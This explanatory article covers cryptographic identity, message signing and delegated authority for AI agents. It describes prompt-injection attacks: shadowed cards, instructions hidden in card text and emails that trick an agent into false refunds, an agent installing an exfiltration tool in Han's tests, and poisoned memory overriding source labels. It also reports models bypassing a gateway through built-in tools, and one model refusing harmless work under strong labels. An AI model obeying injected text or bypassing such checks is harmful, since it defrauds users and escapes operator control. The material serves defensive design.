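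### How A2A signs an Agent Card

Operators that use the A2A protocol publish an Agent Card for each agent, a file with its name, skills, address and login methods. Other agents read the card to decide whether to send work and where to send it. A shortened card for agent B might look like this:

`{"name":"Refund Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"url":"https://refunds.example.com/a2a"}]}`

Version 0.3 of the A2A protocol added a signature field to agent cards, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to make and check the signatures (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The signatures use JSON Web Signature (JWS), a common format for signing JSON data.

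1. B's operator leaves out the signature field and any fields that hold only default values, then writes the rest of the card in canonical JSON.
2. It writes a short header with the signing algorithm and a key identifier, `kid`. The header can also give a web address, `jku`, where the operator lists its public keys.
3. It signs the two together: *s* = Sign(private key, header ‖ card).
4. It adds the header and signature to the card and publishes the card at a standard address on its website.
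5. A client, such as agent A, fetches the card and repeats step 1. It finds the public key that matches `kid` and checks the signature.
6. The client decides whether it trusts the signer.

According to the documentation of the software library *car-a2a 0.6.0*, Rust and Python programs would write a card's fields in different orders without the canonical form. Default values cause similar trouble, because a program that restores them before checking a genuine card will reject it.

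Much of this is optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators *may* sign cards, and clients *should* verify any signatures they find. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses these words in the standard technical sense, in which "may" makes something optional and "should" recommends it but allows exceptions. The key address in step 2 is also optional. In the agent-building software AG2, developers have to turn on signing and verifying separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

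If a client accepts unsigned agent cards, an attacker can delete a card's signature, change the address and pass the card on. The client can prevent this by keeping a list of agents whose cards must be signed.

### Accepting a stranger's signature

A client that insists on a valid signature but doesn't care who signed is no safer. An attacker can copy B's card and change one field:

`{"name":"Refund Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"url":"https://refunds.example.net/a2a"}]}`

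The address now ends in .net instead of .com. The attacker signs the new card with their own key and puts the address of their own key list in the header. The client fetches the key from that list and finds the signature valid. It then sends the attacker the customer's order and perhaps a password or access token.

Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this kind of copy "shadowing". He advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, such a trust policy has to settle which signers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card. The A2A standard leaves these decisions to each operator. For B's card, the client could accept only keys it got from B's operator when the two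 companies signed their contract.

The signature also adds little if the client downloads the card directly from B's website over an encrypted connection, because the website's certificate already shows which domain the card came from. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a catalogue or another agent, or when an attacker has broken into the website but not the system that holds the signing key.

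Old cards are another risk. If B's operator moves to a new address and lets the old domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain and hand out the old card, whose signature is still valid. The client needs an expiry date or a record of the newest version to tell that the card is outdated.

An attacker can also hide instructions in a card's descriptions and sample requests, which clients often put into a language model's prompt. A signature from a known company makes this less likely, but a careful client still treats the text as untrusted.

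### From the card to the running process

Agent Cards are public, so anyone can serve an exact copy of one, including its signature. The signature shows who approved the card but not which program is serving it. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the card to a business card, on which anyone can print that they are a doctor.

Red Hat's developers address this with SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to running programs, which engineers call workloads. They use it in Kagenti, open-source software for managing agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. For agent B, it would work like this:

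1. An administrator decides that B runs in the `payments` part of the system under the account `refund-agent`. Its SPIFFE name is then `spiffe://example.com/ns/payments/sa/refund-agent`.
2. When a copy of B starts, SPIRE, the software that issues SPIFFE identities, checks which part and account it is running under.
3. SPIRE issues a private key and a certificate that contains the name.
4. A helper program uses the key to sign B's card and includes the certificates in the signature.
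5. Kagenti checks the signature, traces the certificates back to SPIRE, and compares the name with the one it expects for this card.

If another program in the same system copies the card, that program's certificate will have the wrong name and it will fail step 5. In strict mode, Kagenti then marks the card as untrusted and can cut the program off from most network traffic. In audit mode, meant for companies that are still introducing the system, Kagenti records a warning but still trusts the card.

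The name in step 1 refers to an account, so all 20 copies of B share it, and it stays the same when the operator installs a new model. An agent keeps its valid certificate even after it follows a prompt injection. Red Hat's developers add that an attacker who breaks into the system that builds B could insert an altered card, which the real workload would then sign. They plan to have the build system sign the card too, using Sigstore, so an attacker would need to compromise both systems.

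SPIFFE is easiest to use within one company. A client outside that company has to decide whether to accept certificates from B's SPIRE server. If it does, it relies on the company's administrators to assign names honestly.

### Who can issue, revoke and observe

Agents from different companies need some shared way to find each other's keys. A2A has no standard registry, so operators have three main options.

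A central registry lists agents and vouches for them. A certificate authority signs certificates for agents' keys, as it does for websites. A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that an agent's operator creates on its own. It comes with a document that lists the agent's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, the document may be stored on a website, on a blockchain or elsewhere.

| | Who issues the identity | Who can revoke it | Who can observe its use |
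|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The registry's operator | The registry's operator | The registry, which can see who searches for which agent |
| Certificate authority | The authority, after checking the applicant | The authority | The authority sees each application; public logs may show certificates to everyone |
| DID | The agent's operator | The agent's operator | Whoever hosts the document, and anyone who can read a public record of changes |

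A registry can remove a malicious agent for everyone at once. It can also remove a competitor's agent, and anyone who steals the registry's signing key can create identities at will. No registry can take a decentralized identifier (DID) away from its owner, but a single fraudster may own many DIDs.

A client therefore learns little from a DID about who is behind an agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) combines DIDs with verifiable credentials, the signed digital documents that W3C standardised. A bank could issue its payments agent a credential stating that the agent works for the bank, and could later revoke the credential without changing the DID. But the client still needs an issuer it trusts, in this case the bank, and has to know that issuer's key.

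*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a group of cooperating registries that tie each identity to a piece of hardware. Each new identity would require another device, which is meant to stop one person from posing as many independent agents. This would make fraud more expensive, but a well-funded fraudster could buy the devices.

### Skills that someone else has checked

The list of skills in an Agent Card has the same weaknesses as a dataset label. B's operator can write "checks every refund for fraud" and sign the card whether or not B does so. The protocol also doesn't define what a skill means. Ghumare notes that each skill consists of names, tags and examples, so a client often needs a language model to judge whether it fits the task.

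*AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes that outside experts check and sign such claims. An AgentFacts file has ten categories, including the underlying model, capabilities, permissions, legal compliance and performance. In Grogan's example, a financial company hires an agent to prepare regulatory reports. The agent's maker signs the file, a compliance consultancy signs to confirm the agent's knowledge of the rules, and a cybersecurity firm signs its assessment of the security controls. Each signature has a date, a scope and a level of confidence. The customer sets a policy on whose signatures to accept for which claims.

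Each category can have its own expiry date, because response times change faster than compliance certificates. The customer then adds its own limits, such as which databases the agent may read.

This is better evidence than the maker's word, provided the validators test the agent themselves and have a reputation to lose. The cryptography verifies only who signed, so Grogan overstates the result by calling it "cryptographically-verified facts".

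Grogan also argues that having several validators eliminates single points of trust failure. This limits the damage one bad validator can do, but in the example only the consultancy checks the agent's knowledge of the rules, so a mistake there would go unnoticed. The customer has to trust each validator on its own subject, as well as whoever recommended the validators, and should also ask who paid for the tests.

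Updates are a bigger problem for agents than for datasets. If the maker replaces the model on Tuesday, a safety test signed on Monday no longer describes the agent, even if the test's expiry date is months away. The validator's statement should therefore include the software and model versions, and the customer should ignore the statement if either has changed.

### Keeping the private key away from the agent

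Everything so far assumes that only the right party can use the key. Keeping the key where an agent can read it is risky, because an attacker who can add text to the agent's input may be able to make it print anything it can read. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that developers often leave keys and access tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, which many agents can open.

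The safer design puts the key in a separate component that signs on the agent's behalf. ScrambleID's *What Is AI Agent Identity* lists three places to keep the key: a security chip in the computer (a TPM), a dedicated signing device (an HSM), or the operating system's protected key storage. The agent sends the data to be signed and gets back a signature, but never receives the key.

Keeping an agent's signing key inside a chip stops an attacker from copying the key, but not from misusing it. If a hidden line in an email causes agent A to request a false refund, A can still use the chip to sign the request. However, the attacker cannot sign anything more once the operator shuts A down, whereas a thief with a copy of the key could keep signing from another machine. The operator can also put a program in front of the chip that blocks certain requests, such as refunds above $200.

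Many agents use bearer tokens instead of signatures. A bearer token is a password-like string that works for whoever presents it. NIST recommends tokens that work only if the sender also proves it holds a particular private key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

Short lifetimes limit the damage a thief can do with a stolen credential. If a certificate lasts an hour and is stolen at a random moment, the thief can use it for 30 minutes on average. With an API key that lasts a year, the average is six months. A program that sends one request per second could still send 1,800 requests in 30 minutes, and a thief who still controls the agent's machine may also receive the next certificate.

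The operator can also revoke a stolen credential early, but only after noticing the theft, and clients then have to learn of the revocation. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft for the IETF, suggests requiring frequent renewal, having clients check a status list, or having the issuer send out notices. If a client downloads the status list every ten minutes, a thief can keep using the credential for up to ten minutes after it is revoked. If the list is unavailable, the client must either refuse honest agents or risk accepting stolen credentials, and for payments, refusing is usually cheaper.

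The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that many identity risks for agents come from such management failures, including unsigned metadata, keys registered by hand, and weak revocation. NIST (2026) has since addressed part of the problem in guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, finalised in September 2026. The guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

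### NIST's advice and the privacy objection

NIST has also begun a series of posts on agent identity. The August post was followed in October by *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). The August post makes these recommendations:

- Give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it.
- Don't lend an agent a person's login.
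- Use short-lived credentials that allow only what the task requires and work only with the intended service.
- Run agents on personal computers inside a restricted environment.

The second recommendation is meant to preserve accountability. If Alice gives agent A her password, the company's records will show that Alice requested the refund, and nobody can later tell whether she or the agent made the request. NIST admits that the advice is harder to apply to consumers, because a shop doesn't control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from the customer whose login it uses.

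Industry groups argue in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that websites need to distinguish people, authorised agents and malicious bots. Most bot detectors try to block all automation, so they would also block an agent sent by a customer. The groups therefore ask for standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who authorised it.

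Flanagan objects that such links could expose people's private lives. Her example is someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline, the hotel and the clinic all see the same agent identifier, they could combine what they know about that person. She points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission.

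Nandakumar and Jennings try to reduce this exposure with a selective-disclosure card, which lets an agent show some fields of its card and hide others. For each field that the agent may hide, the registry picks a random value, called a salt, and computes

*d* = H(salt, field name, value)

The registry signs a list of salted hashes of the card's fields instead of the fields themselves. To reveal its skills, the agent sends the skills and their salt, and the client computes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. The agent also signs a fresh statement containing the time, the client's name and a hash of what it has revealed. This signature proves that the agent holds the card's private key, so someone who has only copied the card can't use it.

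The salt stops a client from confirming a guess about a hidden field, just as secret random values can protect hashed training records. The draft calls for a different salt for each field, but most of its worked examples reuse the same one. If a developer copied those examples, revealing one field would also reveal the salt for every field still hidden.

Different services, such as an airline and a clinic, can link an agent's presentations to each other by comparing identifiers, although Nandakumar and Jennings state that their design prevents this. Every presentation includes the agent's identifier, and the draft requires that identifier to stay the same even when the registry issues a new card.

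A registry could instead give the agent a different identifier and key for each service, and keep a private record of which ones belong together. The airline and the clinic could no longer match their records, but a court could still ask the registry who was responsible for a fraudulent booking. However, the registry would then hold the most revealing record, and customers would have to trust it to keep that record secret.

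## Signed messages between agents

Even if agent B knows which key belongs to agent A, a request that reaches B through other software may not be the request A sent. Most agents protect their traffic with TLS, the encryption behind https addresses. TLS hides a message from eavesdroppers and reveals any change in transit, but only within a single connection.

Suppose A sends its refund request to agent C, a coordinator that passes jobs to specialists:

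1. A opens a TLS connection to C and asks for a refund of $120 on order 81.
2. C decrypts the request so that it can decide which agent should handle it.
3. C opens a second TLS connection, to B, and asks for a refund of $1,200.

Both connections have worked as designed. B can confirm that nobody changed the request after C sent it, but can't see what A asked for. An attacker may have taken over C, or C's model may have misread the amount. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an intermediary can change a request even if the agents at both ends of every connection prove their identity with certificates. The intermediary can also be something other than an agent, such as the gateway described in *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), which decrypts traffic before passing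 it to an application.

If A signs the request itself, C can forward the signature and B can check it with A's public key. The check fails if C has changed the amount. C can still read, delay or discard the request. The agents also need TLS, because a signature doesn't encrypt the message, and an eavesdropper who captures a signed message can try to reuse it.

### A signed message, field by field

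A signature on the words "refund $120 on order 81" alone would stay valid forever, whoever received it. A therefore signs a short record that also names the two agents and limits when B may accept the request:

`{"from":"agent-a.example.com","to":"refunds.example.com","content_hash":"5be1...","time":1796472000,"nonce":"n7Qx40Lt"}`

The time is noon UTC on December 5, 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The nonce is a random value that A uses only once. A writes the record in canonical JSON, signs it, and sends it with the request and the signature.

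| Field | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Sender | If A's operator uses one key for several agents, take a request signed by an agent that may not ask for refunds and present it as A's |
| Receiver | Pass the request to another shop's refund agent, which also has an order 81 |
| Content hash | Change $120 to $1,200 |
| Time | Hold the request back for six months, until B has deleted its record of the nonce |
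| Nonce | Send the request five times in a minute, so that B pays $600 |
| Signature | Write any message at all and put A's name on it |

The timestamp and nonce together protect against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. Without a time limit, B would have to store every nonce forever. If B rejects messages more than 300 seconds old, it can delete each nonce once its message passes that age. At 50 messages a second, B would need to store about 15,000 nonces at a time.

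B should record a nonce only after checking the signature. Otherwise an attacker could copy the nonce from A's message into a forged message that reaches B first, and B would then reject the real request as a repeat.

A nonce doesn't prevent duplicate requests caused by legitimate retries. If agent A asks agent B to refund order 81, gets no reply and asks again, it signs a new message with a new nonce, so B also has to check whether it has already refunded the order.

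### aiAuthZ and its shared keys

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) applies a similar scheme to the messages that people send their agents. The messages go through a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't log in to. The gateway also has to approve the agent's tool calls.

Each message carries a code computed over five fields: the user, the session, the hash of the content, a nonce and the time. The gateway checks them in three steps:

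1. It rejects the message if the time falls outside a window, 300 seconds by default.
2. It computes the code itself and compares the two.
3. It adds the nonce to a store, in a single operation that fails if the nonce is already there.

If the gateway looked up the nonce and saved it in separate operations, two copies of a message that arrived at the same moment could both pass. Kodathala also warns that a gateway running as several processes needs one shared store. With separate stores, an attacker could use the same message once at each process.

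The scheme has no receiver field. This matters less here because each user shares a secret key with the gateway, and the authentication code would fail at any gateway that didn't hold that key. Anyone can check a public-key signature, so agents that use public-key signatures have to name the receiver.

Every tool call must refer to the user's latest verified message. If another person in a shared channel writes that the owner has approved a deletion, the gateway still applies the sender's permissions, not the owner's. Kodathala tested this on nine attacks based on a published collection of agent failures. The full system blocked all nine. It blocked only four when it checked what each tool call would do but not who had asked for it. In the other five, the attacker posed as someone else and used a tool the real owner was allowed to use.

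The code is an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key as well as the data:

*t* = HMAC(*K*, user ‖ session ‖ H(content) ‖ nonce ‖ time)

Alice and the gateway both hold *K*, so the gateway can make valid codes for messages Alice never sent. If she denies having asked for a refund, the gateway's operator can produce a message with a valid code, but a court can't tell whether Alice or the operator computed it. A public-key signature would be better evidence, because the operator would not have Alice's private key. Kodathala acknowledges this and suggests adding public-key signatures where outsiders may need to settle disputes. Shared keys also create a security risk, as Backman and colleagues note, because an attacker who takes over the receiver can impersonate any sender whose key the receiver holds.

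Kodathala chose shared keys partly because they are faster than public-key signatures. Speed is a weak reason for most agents, since the model calls in these tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds and a public-key signature usually takes less than a millisecond. Shared keys also become harder to manage as the number of agents grows. If 20 agents all talk to each other, they need 190 shared keys, one for each pair of agents, but signatures require only 20 key pairs, one for each agent.

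### HTTP Message Signatures

RFC 9421, by Backman and colleagues, specifies how to sign web requests. Proxies often reorder or rewrite parts of a request, so a signature on the exact bytes would often fail. Richer, one of the standard's editors, explained on a mailing list that the programs at either end also often can't see those bytes. The sender therefore chooses which parts to sign, and both sides write those parts out in a fixed format before signing or checking.

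For the refund, A could sign B's web address, the request method, a hash of the body, the signature's start and expiry times, a nonce, and the name of A's key. These cover every row of the table above.

An attacker can change any part of a message that the signature doesn't cover. HTTP Message Signatures protects the body only through a separate field, Content-Digest, which contains the body's hash. The receiving agent must check the signature on that field and then check that the hash matches the body it received. If it skips the second check, it will accept a payment request that an attacker has changed to $1,200, because the signature is still valid.

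Developers sometimes turn off signature checks while they fix a fault. Genuine messages still get through, so the missing checks may go unnoticed. Backman and colleagues advise testing with invalid signatures as well as valid ones.

These signatures remain valid through most proxies, but they don't solve the problem with agent C, because C writes a new request to B and A's signature covers the request A sent to C. B would need a copy of the original request to check the signature, and the standard doesn't define a format for storing or forwarding one. Rundgren (2025), who also worked on the JSON canonicalization scheme, pointed out this gap on the same mailing list and is developing signature formats for messages that pass through several parties.

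### Web Bot Auth

AI companies already use HTTP Message Signatures in Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets crawlers and agents identify themselves to websites. Websites used to recognise bots by the name in the request, which anyone can copy, or by their network address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the alternative:

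1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block requests by that address.

A valid signature shows that someone with the matching private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to make the request.

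The draft requires the agent to sign the website's name but not the page, the method or the body. An attacker who sees a signed request could reuse its signature for any other request to that site until it expires. The draft allows up to 24 hours as good practice, compared with five minutes for aiAuthZ. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, recommends about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated nonces. The draft's minimum requirements suit crawlers, which mostly fetch pages and send no body. An agent that requests refunds should also sign the body's hash and a nonce, and the receiver has to check both.

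Many large companies have adopted the protocol since Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's browser for agents sign their requests, and that Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment systems on the same foundation. But Google calls its signatures experimental, signs only some requests, and advises websites to keep using network addresses as their main check. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, 2026, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). The protocol is not yet a finished standard. An IETF working group adopted it as a draft on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

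Engineers disagree about whether these signatures are secure enough. Rundgren was replying to Christopher Patton of Cloudflare, who had written that he and a colleague feared they were not. Patton proposed tying each signature to the TLS connection that carries it, so a copy would fail on any other connection. Benjamin (2025) objected that HTTP Message Signatures are complicated only because they have to stay valid through intermediaries, which a signature tied to one connection can't do. He suggested a simpler existing standard instead. Patton's proposal would suit an agent that connects directly to a website, but it wouldn't help when A sends a message to B through C.

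Critics also worry about Cloudflare's power. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, argues that the company designed its version for bots first and made itself the judge of who is trustworthy. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* raises a similar concern about its list of blocked bots, which Cloudflare could maintain without any signatures. The draft lets any website check signatures itself, but in practice most leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, so the objection has some merit.

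A website also can't tell from a shared agent's signature which customer is using the agent, a problem that Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes. If one customer abuses the site, blocking the agent's key also blocks the agent's other customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that websites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account. But if an agent sent the same value to every website, it would create the tracking risk that Flanagan describes.

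### Signed envelopes for longer routes

In October 2026, Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange proposed an architecture for messages that pass through several agents. The sender would put its request in a signed envelope, and the intermediate agents would forward the envelope unopened or at least unaltered. The recipient could then check the sender's signature however many agents had handled the message.

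The envelope uses CBOR, a compact binary format, and COSE, a standard for signing it. Budzyn and colleagues prefer these to JSON because an agent that reads a JSON message and writes it out again may change its bytes. Canonical JSON also solves this, but only if every agent that signs or checks a message applies the same rules.

Under the same proposal, each agent would also attach a zero-knowledge proof that its request follows a policy set by whoever issued the task. For example, A could prove that a refund is below $200 without revealing the amount to C. As with proofs of training, B can check such a proof far faster than A can make it. The message grows each time an agent adds a proof, which could be a problem for small devices.

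The proposal combines these envelopes with TLS, a shared ledger of identities and software that monitors the agents' behaviour. Budzyn and colleagues report no tests of the whole system. A fraudulent refund of $120 would pass because, as they acknowledge, a false or malicious result still produces a valid proof if it satisfies the policy.

### Source labels for a model to read

A simpler approach would be to give the model each message's source and let it decide how much to trust the message. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested this in October 2026 by adding written labels to unsigned messages that agents received over the A2A protocol.

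In the attack, one agent asked another to install a tool that would send back a secret file, which was actually a decoy. Han compared a weak label, which stated only that the message had arrived over A2A, with a strong one, which added that it came from another agent and that the model should not trust it or follow instructions inside it. With the strong label, the system prompt repeated the warning. In half the runs, the attacker also added a line that made the message look as if it came from the user.

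Han tried each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three agent programs with each of five models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K2.7 Code and Qwen3.8 Max), for a total of 1,200 runs. Han also ran two of the programs without a label. Each figure in the table shows how often the model failed to refuse in 100 runs.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged source | Strong label | Strong label, forged source |
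|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | Not run | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label helped a great deal when the attacker didn't forge the source. A single forged line removed most of that benefit in Claude Code and about half of it in Hermes, but had no clear effect in OpenClaw. With the strong label and no forgery, GLM and Qwen refused every time, but Kimi failed to refuse in 62% of runs.

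The agent's memory had a larger effect than the label. In another 320 runs with DeepSeek, Han gave agents a record of how a similar task had gone before. The model failed to refuse in 81% of runs if the record described a success and in 6% if it described a failure, compared with 40% without a record. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory may therefore be able to overcome the effect of a label.

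Strong labels can also block legitimate work. In Claude Code, GLM registered a harmless calculator tool in all 20 runs without a label and refused in all 20 with one. OpenClaw completed every harmless task with or without a label.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Han ran the conditions one after another instead of mixing them, and the runs without a label took place on different days. A smaller same-day comparison also found that weak labels reduced the failure rate, but by less, and the difference could have been due to chance. The attacker also used one fixed method, while a real attacker would try others.

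Han concludes that a statement of where a message came from is "part of the content, not a proof of the content". An attacker can write such a statement just as easily as an honest sender can. Han adds that the results don't apply to signed messages, because a receiver that can verify a message's source can reject a forged one.

### Why ordinary code has to check the signature

Software has to reject a message that fails its signature check before the model reads it. The check takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which ordinary software does reliably in a fraction of a second. A model asked to do it might write "signature valid" without doing the arithmetic, and text in an attacker's message could prompt it to do so.

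For the refund, B's operator could arrange the check like this:

1. Ordinary code checks the signature and the other fields, and discards the message if any check fails.
2. The code stores the verified sender's name where the model can't change it.
3. The model reads the request and proposes a refund.
4. The code looks up what that sender may request, and either pays or refuses.

The code can also give the model the sender's name as a label, which may make the model more cautious. But the payment shouldn't depend on how the model reads that label, because a forged line elsewhere in the message could contradict it.

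The arrangement fails if the model can act without going through the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action instead of the gateway. The most reliable remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, so that tools that bypass it can't access the account. Kodathala offers this as an option, but each operator has to set it up.

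### Correctly signed requests from a deceived agent

The main objection to signed messages is that they don't stop prompt injection. An agent deceived by a hidden line in an email still fills in every field correctly, so the receiving agent's checks all pass.

One of Kodathala's experiments shows this limit. It tested two models on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that the models made, including payments to the attacker and password changes. It did so because its rules limited what the user could do, mainly through a list of approved payees. The signatures played no part, because the injected instructions ran in the session of a user who had signed in properly. The payee list also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80%.

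Signing still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive A or gain use of its key. Without signatures, anyone who can reach B can write a request in A's name, and C can alter any request it forwards. After a fraud, the signed request also helps A's operator search its records for the email that caused the fraud.

To stop the refund itself, B needs limits on what A may request, or evidence that doesn't depend on A's claims. For example, B could require an approval that Alice has signed with her own key, an approach that Ghosh develops in Proof-Carrying Messages.

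## Signed authority and evidence for what agents claim

Before agent B pays the $120 refund that agent A requested for order 81, it needs to verify who sent the request, who approved it, and whether the events A cites happened. A's signature shows only who sent the request. To verify A's claims about the approval and the events, B needs evidence that A could not have made up.

Letting B's language model judge such claims by how they sound would be risky. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) tested one leading model on 53 questions and, in some trials, gave it an incorrect claim before it answered. The model adopted the claim in 54.2% of trials when it could not check it, and in 4.2% when it could check it fully. Liu treats the results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed.

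### Permission that can only shrink

A delegation chain is a series of signed grants that passes a person's authority to an agent, and from that agent to others. For the refund, it could work like this:

1. Alice allows A to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour, and to pass this permission on.
2. A hands the job to C, the coordinator, with a limit of $150.
3. C asks B for $120 and attaches both grants.

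B checks the signatures, confirms that A or C was entitled to use each grant, and compares the request with every limit in the chain. The request for $120 passes. B would refuse a request from C for $500, even if the signature on it were valid.

Each grant may narrow the one before it but never widen it. If *S*<sub>0</sub> is the set of requests that Alice's grant allows, *S*<sub>1</sub> the set that the next grant allows, and so on, then

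*S*<sub>n</sub> ⊆ … ⊆ *S*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>0</sub>

The last agent therefore can't request anything Alice did not allow, no matter how many agents come between them. The table applies Ghosh's rules for Proof-Carrying Messages to some grants that A might try to give C.

| Grant from A to C | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $150, order 81, 30 minutes | Valid | Every limit is at least as tight as Alice's |
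| Exactly $120, order 81, 30 minutes | Valid | $120 is below $200 |
| Up to $250, order 81, 30 minutes | Refused | The amount is higher |
| Up to $50, any order, 30 minutes | Refused | It drops the limit to order 81 |
| Up to $150, order 81, two hours | Refused | It outlasts Alice's grant |

The software compares limits one at a time using a fixed table, so it refuses some harmless grants. For example, "at least 81 and at most 81" allows only order 81, but the software doesn't treat it as "exactly 81". Ghosh accepted this so that every program would reach the same answer.

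In several older systems, such as Macaroons and Biscuit, whoever holds a grant can add limits to it and pass it on. Ghosh gives agents no signing keys. A separate service signs each grant after checking it, and B checks the whole chain again. Alice approves the exact terms but doesn't sign anything herself. The service records her answer and signs the grant. The service refuses if the approver is an agent or is the one receiving the permission. These grants last at most 24 hours because the protocol has no way to revoke them. B must still decide whether Alice is allowed to approve refunds.

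### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies are building similar limits into online shopping. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, and version 0.2, from April 2026, lets an agent buy things while its user is away. Suppose Alice wants a tennis racket for under $300 from a particular shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a process along these lines:

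1. The shopping agent drafts two "open" mandates with Alice's limits, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
2. Alice approves them on a trusted screen, which no language model may control. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent chooses a racket, and the shop signs the final order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. Both contain the hash of the order the shop signed.
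5. The shop checks the purchase mandate, and the company that supplies Alice's payment details checks the payment mandate. Each compares the order with her limits.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The shared hash prevents anyone from using the payment mandate for a different order. If Alice is present, she approves the final order directly. Her approval may be signed with a key other than her own, because a shop may also accept mandates from a list of trusted agent providers. In that case, the shop relies on the provider to have asked her.

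Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a similar system that Mastercard developed with Google. The system uses three signed layers when an agent makes a purchase on its own.

| Who signs | What the layer contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of Alice's card | Her identity and her device's public key | About a year |
| Alice's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
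| The agent | The final order and payment | About five minutes |

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents Verifiable Intent for Mastercard as a way for people to know that an agent does "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". The system checks less than that, because software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant but treats details such as brand, colour and size as information only. If the agent bought Alice a child's racket for $290, the purchase could pass every check.

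In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop shared standards from both systems. AP2 does not yet cover one agent passing a mandate to another, so it could not handle A's grant to C.

The more serious limitation is that a mandate protects a decision only once someone has signed it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) points out that product listings, tool results and other agents' messages shape the purchase before then. Hidden text in a listing could lead the agent to choose a $290 racket over an equally good $90 one when both are within Alice's limit. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) likewise concludes that AP2's checks don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

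Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to test.

AP2 forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several orders under the same permission. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it would be unwise to rely on the agent to obey. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements make the verifiers responsible for rejecting reused mandates and enforcing total spending limits.

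### Signed records of what an agent did

A mandate shows what someone allowed, but B also needs to know what A has done. Several drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 propose signed records of agents' actions. They build on SCITT, the transparency-log architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the IETF published in June. IETF's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) argues that A2A provides no evidence that would stop an agent's operator from denying what the agent did.

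The draft *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a record of the decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before it takes place. A second draft, IETF's *Agent Action Capsules* (2026), covers what the agent then did, including cases where something stopped it. Its format separates sending an instruction from observing its result, so for the refund, "B told the bank to pay $120" and "the bank confirmed the payment" would be different states.

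Recording refusals is useful too. If a log contains only successful actions, an auditor can't tell whether the limits ever blocked anything.

An earlier IETF draft of SCITT compares the log service to a notary, who stamps a document and records it. Like a notary's stamp, a log entry for "A fetched order 81 at 11:58" commits A's operator to the statement but doesn't show that A fetched the order.

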